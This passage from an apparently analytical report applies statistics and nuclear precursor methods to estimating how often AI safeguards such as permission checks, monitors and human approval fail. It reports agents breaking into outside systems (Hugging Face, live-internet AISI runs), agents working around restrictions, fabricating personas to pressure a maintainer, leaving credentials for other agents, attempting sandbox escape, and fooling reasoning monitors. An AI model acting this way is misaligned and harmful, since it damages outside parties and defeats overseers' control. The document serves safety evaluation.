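They also differ on whether agents falsified records. OpenAI states that no attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found altered commands or results in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, although all of those they noticed were small experiments. The two statements may refer to different logs. A reviewer would need to know which logs each one covers, because an automated check is unreliable if the records it reads have been altered.

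Outside evidence supports part of OpenAI's account. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog, which makes the package server's software, has published fixes for eight security flaws and credited OpenAI with reporting them. Hugging Face had also recorded the package server's address during its own investigation, before it knew who was behind the attack.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Forlini also points out that the company's report omits the exact instructions given to the agents, any code, and the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's technical timeline included code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI in July to release the details for others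 to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Wijk and colleagues fill part of the gap by quoting many of the agents' messages and reporting that each agent's instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw in its target. The agents discussed this restriction at length and tried to get around it, which makes it harder to blame the break-in on a vague prompt.

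For a review of safeguards, the more important omissions concern what people did. OpenAI does not explain what happened to the May observation, why staff let the June run continue, or what evidence persuaded managers that testing could safely resume on 7 July. The company could have stopped the sequence at any of these points. OpenAI says it is still examining how it responds to such incidents, and it accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

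According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a broader inquiry in which independent investigators would examine which safeguards were active during an incident and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### What remains unknown about customer products

The incident adds nothing to the failure rate of OpenAI's production filters, because they were off and faced no demands.

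The conditions were also far from ordinary use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, allowed some of them much larger reasoning budgets than its products do, and gave many of them tasks they probably could not complete. The agents then found one another on a shared server. A customer running one coding agent on a solvable task would create few of these conditions, but one running hundreds of agents with shared credentials would create more of them and could learn from the failures of containment and escalation, even though the filters were off in OpenAI's test.

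The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's training is somewhat more direct. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the agents did not use a special version with its refusals removed, although the filters were off and OpenAI had reduced other safeguards. Some of these agents still used stolen credentials and ran code on Hugging Face's systems. Training alone therefore did not restrain a model that customers use, at least in this test. The case does not show how often the model would behave this way with a commercial product's instructions and filters in place.

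When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. These false alarms delayed the analysis until staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own machines. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

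## Estimating how often a safeguard fails

The Hugging Face case is enough to judge each safeguard involved, but one event is not enough to estimate how often any of them fails. To estimate that, an operator needs to count how many demands each safeguard faced and how many of those it failed on. Most operators will have only a few failures to count, so they also need to know how much chance could have distorted the result.

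### Three safeguards and a year of records

In a hypothetical year of records, 10,000 risky attempts (actions that should not go ahead) reach a permission check, which misses 200. Those 200 then reach a monitor that can block actions, and it misses 30. The 30 go to staff for approval, along with 20 more that arrive through an old tool with no other safeguard. Staff wrongly approve five of these 50 attempts.

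| Safeguard | Demands | Misses | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1.7 to 2.3% |
| Monitor | 200 | 30 | 15% | 10 to 21% |
| Human approval | 50 | 5 | 10% | 3 to 22% |

Dividing by the wrong number of demands gives a badly wrong failure rate. The monitor misses 15% of what reaches it, but dividing its 30 misses by all 10,000 attempts gives 0.3%, which makes it look far more reliable than the permission check. An analyst who forgets the old tool would divide the five wrong approvals by 30 and get 17% for human approval instead of 10%.

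The interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the records reasonably well. Staff who miss 10% of risky requests in the long run would miss about five in 50, but staff who miss 5% or 20% could also miss five by chance. The upper end of the interval is about 22%, the rate at which staff would have only a 2.5% chance of missing five or fewer. The lower end is about 3.3%, the rate at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of missing five or more. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, and most statistical software can calculate it.

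With large counts, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ demands)

This gives 10 to 20% for the monitor, which is close to the exact result. For human approval it gives 2 to 18%, where the upper limit is too low. Errors in the upper limit matter most, so an operator with only a few misses should use the exact method.

We can't tell from these records whether the monitor or human approval is less reliable. The monitor's estimated failure rate is 15% and human approval's is 10%, but nearly all of the monitor's interval lies inside the interval for human approval.

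The intervals also assume that the demands are independent trials, which is false when agents retry. Suppose the monitor's 200 demands came from 20 sessions, and in each session an agent tried the same action ten times. If the monitor either caught all ten attempts or missed all ten, the 30 misses came from just three sessions. The rate is still 15%, but the operator has three failures in 20 independent trials, so the interval widens to 3 to 38%.

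The AI Incident Database groups related events as "incident variants", which Paeth and colleagues describe as events with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known incident. An operator could group retries in the same way, then calculate the failure rate twice, first counting each attempt and then counting each group. If the two results differ much, it is safer to report the wider interval.

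### Why the last safeguard has the least data

The estimate for the permission check is based on 10,000 demands and the estimate for human approval on 50, because each safeguard stops most attempts before they reach the next. Without the old tool, only 30 attempts would have reached staff.

To measure the failure rate of human approval to within about two percentage points, the operator would need roughly 860 demands. At 50 a year, that would take 17 years, and neither the agents nor the staff would stay the same for that long. Improving the earlier safeguards makes the rate even harder to measure, because fewer risky attempts reach staff. If the operator halved the monitor's misses, staff would face 35 a year.

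Yet only the attempts that the last safeguard misses do harm. If staff face another 50 risky attempts next year, the interval implies that they would wrongly approve about 2 to 11 of them on average. More precise data on the permission check would hardly narrow that range.

One solution is to create demands on purpose, as Anthropic did with 1,053 planted commands in its permission-prompt experiment. An operator could plant harmless imitations of risky requests among the real ones and reach 860 demands within months. The imitations need to resemble attempts that have already got past the permission check and the monitor. If they are more obvious, staff will catch more of them and the operator will underestimate the failure rate. Staff who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual.

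### When nothing has failed yet

Suppose staff had wrongly approved none of the 50 attempts. The observed failure rate would be zero, but that would not show that staff never make mistakes. With no failures in *n* demands, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 6% for 50 demands.

The rule gives the highest true failure rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If demands are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% at the upper end, because a failure rate can't be below zero.

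An operator needs about 300 demands without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. A safeguard against a rare event may never face that many.

The rule is inaccurate when there are very few demands, but the exact calculation still works. Anthropic checked its product safeguards against the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. The cyber classifiers from its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in auto mode would have blocked two. No misses in three demands is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and one miss in three is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The results help in deciding what to repair, because they identify a particular break-in that auto mode would have missed, but they are almost useless for estimating failure rates.

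A single good outcome can also make a safeguard look more reliable than it is. In one of those break-ins, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped the attack, so a reviewer might have partly credited its training. But the model continued attacking in most of the new runs when Anthropic restarted it from different points in the same transcript. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

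### Counts without demands

Calculating a safeguard's failure rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of demands, meaning the times the safeguard was needed. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents in which an agent got past a permission check, and another reports 10. If agents made 2 million risky attempts at the first company and 100,000 at the second, the failure rates are 2 and 10 per 100,000, so the second company has the weaker check even though it reported fewer incidents.

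Widely used products are especially easy to misjudge in this way. Paeth and colleagues note that when a chatbot has millions of monthly users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. A product can therefore draw thousands of complaints and still have a low error rate. The tens of thousands of episodes under investigation in September are hard to interpret for the same reason.

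The denominator of a failure rate should count demands on the safeguard. In its July review, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into outside organisations, about 4 in 100,000. It later found a seventh and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, so the apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the models' behaviour hadn't changed.

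To estimate how often the models' training failed, the number of break-ins should be divided by the number of runs in which a model was in a position to attack a real outside system. Neither figure does this. Most of those transcripts probably never put a model in that position, so its training had nothing to prevent. If 70 runs had, for example, seven break-ins would mean a failure rate of 10%.

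### Ten of 122 runs at the UK institute

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes the total number of runs, so a failure rate can be calculated. According to the report, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to solve a hacking challenge on them. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

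AISI gives enough detail to separate the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% (rule of three) |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4 to 15% |

The overall 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it doesn't describe any one of them. It would have been higher if more runs had used Mythos 5. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would be a mistake, because several actions came from the same run and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

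Even the ten runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The intervals therefore understate the true uncertainty.

The 21% is how often Mythos 5's training failed as a safeguard under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

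The incident provides very different amounts of evidence about the other safeguards. As in the Hugging Face case, the classifiers were off and faced no demands. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox around AISI's internal systems, so its record should be entered as zero failures in zero demands, not zero in 122. Human review faced one demand and succeeded when the maintainer refused the malicious code, but a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

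### The 1.5% figure for Claude Opus 5.5

The Free Press Journal also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial test runs. This rate measures how often training failed to keep the model inside a boundary when crossing it was the only way to succeed. It would be the same whether the sandbox stopped every attempt or none, so estimating how often the sandbox failed would also require the number of attempts that got out.

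The newspaper also does not give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how precise the percentage is. If Anthropic had seen three attempts in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.3% to 4.3%. With 150 attempts in 10,000 runs, it would be 1.3% to 1.8%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) explains that the company had broadened its testing to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Ordinary work seldom resembles these tests, but an operator whose agents often lack the permissions they need would come closer, because many of the agents' tasks are impossible in practice.

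A model's training also has no single failure rate. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that, in tests of agents without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A model can therefore be better than others at staying within its boundaries but worse at refusing malicious requests, so an operator should keep a separate failure rate for each.

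The AISI and Opus 5.5 figures can't be compared with each other either, because AISI counted harmful actions on the real internet, whereas Anthropic counted attempts to leave a sandbox. Mythos 5 might have a rate of 21% on one measure and a quite different rate on the other.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

The invented records include every miss, but real operators know only about the events their monitor caught and the failures somebody noticed later. If they treat those as the full total, they will underestimate how often the monitor fails.

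A second, independent search can fill part of the gap. Suppose the monitor finds 80 events over some period. Auditors then search the same period's logs without seeing the monitor's alerts, and find 50 events, of which 30 are also on the monitor's list. The audit's 50 events work as a sample of everything that happened. The monitor caught 30 of them, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all events, and that came to 80, the total must be about 133:

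estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 133

Together, the monitor and the auditors found 100 different events (80 + 50 − 30), so about 33 escaped both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

The estimate is uncertain. The monitor caught 30 out of 50, which gives an interval of 45 to 74% for its catch rate and puts the total between about 110 and 180.

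The calculation assumes that the audit is equally likely to find an event whether or not the monitor caught it. This is often false, because both tend to find crude attempts and miss subtle ones. The two lists then overlap too much, and the formula overestimates the share of events the monitor catches. In an extreme case, another 67 events might leave no trace in the logs, so the monitor and the auditors would miss all of them. The formula would still estimate 133 events, but the true total would be 200 and the monitor would have caught only 40% of them.

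An audit that uses a similar method to the monitor it checks will have similar blind spots. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was happening. An audit that gave the same reasoning to another language model might well make the same mistake. Auditors who work from the receiving systems' logs, or read the agent's commands without its explanations, would have a better chance of finding what such a monitor misses.

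The monitor can also look worse than it is if auditors concentrate on places where they know it is weak, because the overlap between their findings and the monitor's is then too small. If they examine only sessions without an alert, there is no overlap and the formula can't be used. Choosing sessions at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them, avoids both problems, but it doesn't help auditors recognise subtle events.

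The estimate also depends on auditors removing false alarms from both lists and recognising when two entries describe the same event. If they failed to match five of the 30 shared events, the overlap would fall to 25, the estimated total would rise to 160 and the monitor's apparent catch rate would drop to 50%.

Anthropic's searches for break-ins illustrate these problems. The July search found three incidents. A later search scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same three incidents and a fourth that staff had already discovered in August, but no others as severe. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, which would mean the July search caught 75% of them.

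That result deserves little confidence. Three out of four gives an interval of 19 to 99%, and the searches were not independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search. Both searches also relied on language models to read the transcripts. Finding the known incidents again is good evidence that the wider search can detect events of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can detect kinds nobody has seen yet.

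The formula also does not show why the July search missed the fourth incident, which was in transcripts that the search never covered. A complete list of tests with internet access would have helped, but a better classifier would not. For a small set of records, reading everything is simpler than estimating. After its first alert, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

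### Who reports, and what they choose to report

Even a correct formula gives the wrong answer if some kinds of failure are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose a safeguard fails on 50 of 1,000 demands. Staff report all ten failures that cause harm but only half of the 40 that don't. The operator then counts 30 failures and calculates a failure rate of 3% instead of 5%. It also concludes that a third of failures cause harm, when the true share is a fifth.

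When comparing companies, the largest source of bias is which ones publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that METR found in public documents with the help of a language model. METR believes most of them occurred in real use. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the incidents, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. METR included every case that the documents described in enough detail, so each developer's count mostly reflects how much detail it chose to publish.

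Some records also favour interesting cases. METR found more than 100 cases of models cheating in its own evaluations, but included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. That is sensible for a collection meant to show what agents can do, but an analyst should not use it to estimate how often they do it, because it leaves out routine failures.

Victims can't correct the record if they don't know an incident happened. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the break-ins it disclosed in July, and neither had noticed. Without Anthropic's own search, the break-ins would not have appeared in any count.

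### When reports rise

A rise in reports can mean that a safeguard is failing more often or that staff are reporting more of its failures. In the earlier example, the safeguard failed 50 times and staff reported half of the harmless failures. If a training course raises that share to 90%, reports rise from 30 to 46, an increase of more than 50%, although the safeguard has not changed.

Breaking the total down by severity can reveal this. There were ten harmful failures before the course and ten after it, and staff reported all of them. Only the reports of harmless failures grew. If the safeguard had become weaker, harmful failures would probably have increased too. But with only ten in each period, the count could change noticeably by chance, so the comparison isn't conclusive by itself.

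Repeating the two-search estimate is a stronger check. Suppose the operator improves its monitor, which then finds 107 events instead of 80. If a new audit shows that the monitor now catches 80% of events instead of 60%, the estimated total is still about 133, so the agents are misbehaving as often as before and the operator is detecting more of it.

Plotting failures by publication date can also create an apparent surge. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, is dated 1 September but describes break-ins between April and July. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. A chart by publication date would show a cluster in late summer, just after the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its records, even though the events were spread over about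 half a year. An operator should therefore plot failures by the date they happened, and treat the most recent months as incomplete because some of their failures are not yet known.

### When an update makes old data stale

A failure rate belongs to a particular version of the model and the safeguard. Suppose the invented operator switched to a new model in the autumn. Before the change, the monitor faced 150 risky attempts and missed 15. Afterwards it faced 50 and missed 15. The combined rate is the same 15% as before, but it describes neither period:

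| Period | Demands on the monitor | Misses | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 150 | 15 | 10% | 6 to 16% |
| New model | 50 | 15 | 30% | 18 to 45% |

The monitor's software may not have changed. The new model could be making attempts that the monitor is worse at recognising. An operator that looked only at the annual figure would miss a threefold rise in the failure rate.

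Differences between real models can be just as large. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems, but a rate measured on Mythos 5 would be a poor guide to either newer model.

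Changes to a safeguard can also distort the counts. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports Anthropic's claim that the safety classifiers on that model would trigger 85% less often than before. On one benchmark, the share of cases that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%. An operator that measured misuse by counting blocked requests would have seen a steep fall after the update, even if its users' behavior hadn't changed. Anthropic attributes much of the change to fewer false alarms. To check that for its own users, an operator would have to compare samples of blocked and allowed requests from before and after the update.

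Relying on old evidence can also leave an outdated decision in place. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

A reasonable compromise after an update is to keep each version's counts separate and use the old failure rate, labelled as provisional, while data on the new version accumulate. Starting again each time would leave most operators with hardly any data. Running stored attempts from earlier incidents through the new version gives early warning of large changes. If human approval has faced 50 risky attempts since the update and missed none, the operator can claim only that its failure rate is probably below 6%, however good its earlier record was.

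## Ranking safeguards by what depends on them

A failure rate shows how weak a safeguard is, but not how much harm would follow if it stopped working. To find the critical safeguards, an operator has to estimate what would happen without each one. Near misses help because each is a real case in which some safeguards had failed and the rest had to prevent harm without them. The nuclear industry has scored its near misses this way since 1979.

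### Accident precursor analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that did not damage a reactor's core but could have led to damage if more had gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) explains how analysts score one. In outline, they:

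1. Take a real event and hold everything that failed in it as failed. If a plant lost its outside power supply, they set the probability of losing it to 1.
2. Give the remaining equipment its ordinary chance of failing, even if it worked on the day.
3. Use a model of the plant to find the combinations of further failures that would damage the core, and add up their probabilities.

The result is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. Analysts can also score equipment that was broken when it wasn't needed, by calculating how much the risk rose while it was out of service. If two pieces of equipment were out of service at once, analysts calculate the risk for the time both were out, which can be much higher than for either alone. For an AI operator, the equivalent would be two weeks with both a filter and human approval turned off.

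An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), nuclear plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and the other 24 yielded nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

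One of the most serious recent cases occurred on 10 August 2020, when high winds from a storm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the emergency equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running.

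Hunter (2021), in *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds*, took as given that outside power was lost and the strainer was clogged. The resulting chance of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. About 35% of the risk came from one sequence, in which both generators and two systems that pump water into the reactor fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes.

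The calculation also identified a critical safeguard that was not used during the storm. Staff decided not to move the plant's portable backup generators and pumps into position, but if that equipment had not been available, the chance of core damage would have been about ten times higher. Preliminary data suggested that portable generators were three to ten times as likely to fail to start as permanent ones, so this safeguard was weak as well as critical. A review of only the safeguards used during the storm would have missed it.

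The score doesn't measure fault. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the event ranked high in risk although the emergency systems remained functional and there were no violations. Some precursors also deserve more attention than others. Hunter reports that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, one of them Duane Arnold, account for about 65% of the total risk.

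The same method works on the invented records used earlier to estimate failure rates. In those records, 10,000 risky attempts reached a permission check, which missed 200. A monitor missed 30 of those 200, and staff had to approve or reject these 30 along with 20 that arrived through an old tool. When the permission check missed an attempt and the monitor blocked it, the chance of harm after the check failed was 15% × 10%, or 1.5%, because both the monitor and staff would have had to miss it. When staff rejected an attempt that came through the old tool, the chance of harm was 10%, because staff were the only safeguard. A log would list both attempts as blocked, but the second was nearly seven times as likely to cause harm.

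For most real AI events, these rates are unknown. To score the false tip to the Philadelphia police, an analyst would need to know how often the spam filter passes such tips and how often staff believe them. Without those figures, the analyst can at least count the safeguards that remained. An event with one safeguard left usually deserves attention before an event with three.

### Two measures of importance

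Precursor analysis scores events. To score the safeguards themselves, engineers use importance measures, two of which come from Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. Risk achievement worth is the number of times expected harm would rise if a safeguard were absent:

risk achievement worth = expected harm without the safeguard ÷ expected harm now

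A safeguard's risk reduction worth measures how much harm would fall if the safeguard worked perfectly. No safeguard will work perfectly, so it is often more useful to calculate how much harm a realistic improvement, such as halving the failure rate, would prevent.

In the invented records, staff wrongly approve 10% of the requests they see, so the expected number of harms is 3 from the 30 requests on the main route and 2 from the 20 that come through the old tool, or 5 in total.

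Without the permission check, all 10,000 attempts would reach the monitor. If the monitor always misses 15%, it would pass 1,500 of them to staff, who would wrongly approve 150. Adding the 2 harms from the old tool gives 152, which is 30.4 times the present 5. The same calculation for each safeguard gives:

| Safeguard | Failure rate | Expected harms without it | Risk achievement worth | Harms saved by halving its failure rate |
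|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 2% | 152 | 30.4 | 1.5 |
| Monitor | 15% | 22 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Human approval | 10% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |

The permission check is the most critical of the three safeguards, followed by human approval and then the monitor, and their failure rates rise in the same order. Improving human approval would help most because it guards both routes. Halving the failure rate of the monitor or the permission check would not reduce the 2 harms from the old tool.

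Vesely and colleagues recommend using risk reduction worth to choose improvements and risk achievement worth to decide what to maintain most carefully. This operator should therefore work on human approval first, but take the most care to prevent anyone from turning off the permission check or loosening its rules. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, makes a similar distinction for groups of events. Ranking the groups by frequency shows where plants are weak, and ranking them by risk shows where plants have less protection.

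The scores are only as precise as the failure rates used to calculate them. Every attempt has to pass human approval, so the risk achievement worth of human approval is 1 divided by its failure rate. That rate could be from about 3% to 22%, so the score could be from about 5 to 30. The permission check's score of 30.4 doesn't depend on how often human approval fails, because a higher failure rate would raise the harm with and without the check in the same proportion. The permission check therefore stays at or near the top, as long as the monitor would miss 15% of the extra attempts.

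Severity can also change the ranking. The table counts every harm equally. If a harm through the old tool were ten times as bad as one on the main route, the permission check's score would fall to 7.4 and the monitor's to 1.7. Human approval would stay at 10 and become the most critical safeguard.

Risk achievement worth also rises when a safeguard improves. If training cut the staff's failure rate to 1%, expected harm would fall from 5 to 0.5, but the score for human approval would rise from 10 to 100. A high score can therefore reflect an excellent safeguard, and comparing scores between companies or years can mislead.

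For the same reason, an operator should be wary of fixed cut-offs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) describes one rule that rated equipment highly important if its risk achievement worth exceeded 2 and it passed a threshold on another measure. Other applications used different numbers, and the committee found that nobody knew how these choices related to actual risk. It wanted expert panels to make the final judgement after seeing how much the ranking changed under other methods and assumptions.

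### When safeguards miss the same attempts

The permission check's score of 30.4 assumes that the monitor would miss 15% of the 9,800 attempts the check stops. This is doubtful because the operator knows that rate only for attempts that get past the check, and the ones it stops may be much easier to recognise.

Suppose the operator runs all 10,000 stored attempts through the monitor, including the ones the check had stopped:

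| Attempts | Number | Missed by the monitor | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the permission check | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Stopped by the permission check | 9,800 | 270 | 2.8% |
| All attempts | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The two safeguards therefore don't fail independently. Ignoring this would cause a serious error if the operator had tested each safeguard separately. The tests would show failure rates of 2%, 3% and 10%, and multiplying them would predict 0.6 harms on the main route:

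10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.6

The true figure is 3, five times as many, because the monitor does worst on exactly the attempts it has to stop.

Dependence also changes the ranking. Without the permission check, the monitor would miss 300 attempts rather than 1,500. Staff would wrongly approve 30 of them, and the old tool would add 2 harms, for a total of 32. That is 6.4 times the present harm, so the permission check scores 6.4 instead of 30.4. The monitor still scores 4.4 and human approval still scores 10, so human approval is now the most critical safeguard.

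This order is less certain than it looks. If staff miss more than about 16% of risky requests, which is consistent with the records, human approval would rank below the permission check. Without the permission check, staff would also have to judge 320 risky requests instead of 50. If the extra work doubled their failure rate to 20%, 64 harms would result, and the permission check's score would be 12.8. Fatigue had a large effect in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, so an operator should not assume that people will perform equally well after another safeguard fails.

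How much harm a better safeguard prevents depends on which attempts it catches. The permission check misses 200 attempts, but the monitor already stops 170 of them. A better check that caught 100 of the 200 would halve the check's failure rate. If all 100 were attempts the monitor already stops, harm would not fall. If they included the 30 that the monitor misses, all 3 harms on the main route would disappear. The 1.5 in the earlier table holds if the better check catches half of the 170 and half of the 30.

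Anthropic's study gives an example of dependence between safeguards. Its testers stopped 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated check also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed, so they helped least where they were most needed. The effect on the total was small because testers caught so few commands overall. If the two safeguards had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both instead of 110. Dependence matters more when both safeguards are strong, because a few shared misses can far exceed the very small number expected from multiplying their failure rates.

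### Common-cause failure

If the permission check and the monitor rely on the same list of dangerous commands, a command missing from the list would get past both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared flaw defeats several safeguards. When safeguards miss the same attempts, that is a good reason to look for a shared flaw, but not proof of one, because some attempts are hard for any safeguard to recognise.

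The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two breakers, either of which was meant to be able to shut down the reactor automatically. In February 1983 both failed to open because the same latch mechanism had stuck in each, so the second breaker added almost no protection against that fault. Operators shut the reactor down by hand seconds later, and the same failure occurred twice within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of core damage at 1 in 200.

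The storm at Duane Arnold could also have caused a failure of this kind. The debris that clogged one strainer built up in the strainer serving the other generator too, though not enough to require a bypass. Hunter therefore replaced the model's general figures with ones for environmental causes, under which 12.6% of strainer failures affect both strainers. If one or both strainers failed once in every 1,000 demands, both would fail together about once in 8,000 demands, compared with less than once in a million if they failed independently.

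AI safeguards can share a flaw because they run on the same model, use the same information or are managed by the same people. For example, Anthropic's test monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 break-in because they relied on the agent's mistaken reasoning. Claude Code's classifier isn't given the agent's explanations, but it could still share other weaknesses with the agent because both are language models.

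Safeguards can also go out of service together. Suppose the permission check and the monitor run on the same server, and a faulty update disables both for one day. About 27 risky attempts would arrive on the main route that day, and staff would wrongly approve 10% of them, adding about 2.7 harms to a yearly total of 5. Losing only the permission check for a day would add at most 0.4 harms, and losing only the monitor would add about 0.05.

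The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components may matter a great deal even when no member of the group does. A table of single safeguards doesn't show this, so an operator should also calculate the score for losing whole groups. For example, losing the permission check and the monitor together would raise harm from 5 to 1,002, about 200 times the present level.

To find safeguards that could fail together, the operator can list what each one depends on, such as its model, rules, server, credentials and the manager who can turn it off. Anything listed under two safeguards could disable both. The list should include budgets and staffing, because Leveson argues that the protective systems at Bhopal were linked by management decisions rather than by a shared part.

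### Agents and attackers adapt

Attackers look for weak routes, whereas a storm hits a plant regardless of how many generators it has. An agent that keeps trying to finish a task may also find a weak route, even when nobody intends harm. OpenAI's agents found one in the package server. A ranking based on last year's attempts could therefore be wrong as soon as an attacker or agent finds an easier route.

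In the invented records, an attempt on the main route has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, while one through the old tool has a 1 in 10 chance. If just 100 of the 10,000 attempts moved to the old tool, expected harm would triple from 5 to about 15. Even if the monitor's miss rate stayed at 15%, the permission check's score would fall from 30.4 to about 11, because much more of the harm would bypass it.

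Nuclear precursor analysis gives little guidance on attackers, because the NRC leaves security-related reports out of the programme. But an operator can adapt the method to attackers by repeating the calculation with more of the attempts assigned to the least protected route. Any safeguard that is the only one on its route should count as critical, even if few attempts have used that route so far. Only 20 recorded attempts came through the old tool, but an attacker who discovered it would have no reason to use anything else.

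Failure rates also need to come from tests in which the tester can change approach after being blocked, because a monitor that stops 85% of single attempts may stop a much smaller share of attackers who keep trying. These adjustments make the ranking more useful but less precise, since nobody knows how many attackers will find a given route.

### Routes to harm that nobody has listed

The calculation includes only the routes that the analyst knows about. If nobody had remembered the old tool, the calculation would give 3 expected harms instead of 5. Halving the failure rate of any of the three safeguards would appear to prevent 1.5 harms, so the operator would see no reason to begin with human approval. The permission check would score 50 rather than 30.4. As the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out, gaps in a risk model distort every importance measure calculated from it.

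The problem is probably worse for AI than for reactors. Engineers know which pipes and cables connect a plant's systems, but an agent with a browser and a command line can combine tools in ways its operator never considered. An analyst listing routes in advance could easily have left out the public code-sharing site where one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish a report.

Incidents can help fill gaps in a risk model. Sattison recommends matching every event to a sequence in the model, and treats a noteworthy event that fits none as a sign that the model may be inadequate. An AI operator could start with a rough diagram of each known route to harm and the safeguards on it, then add a route whenever an event doesn't fit.

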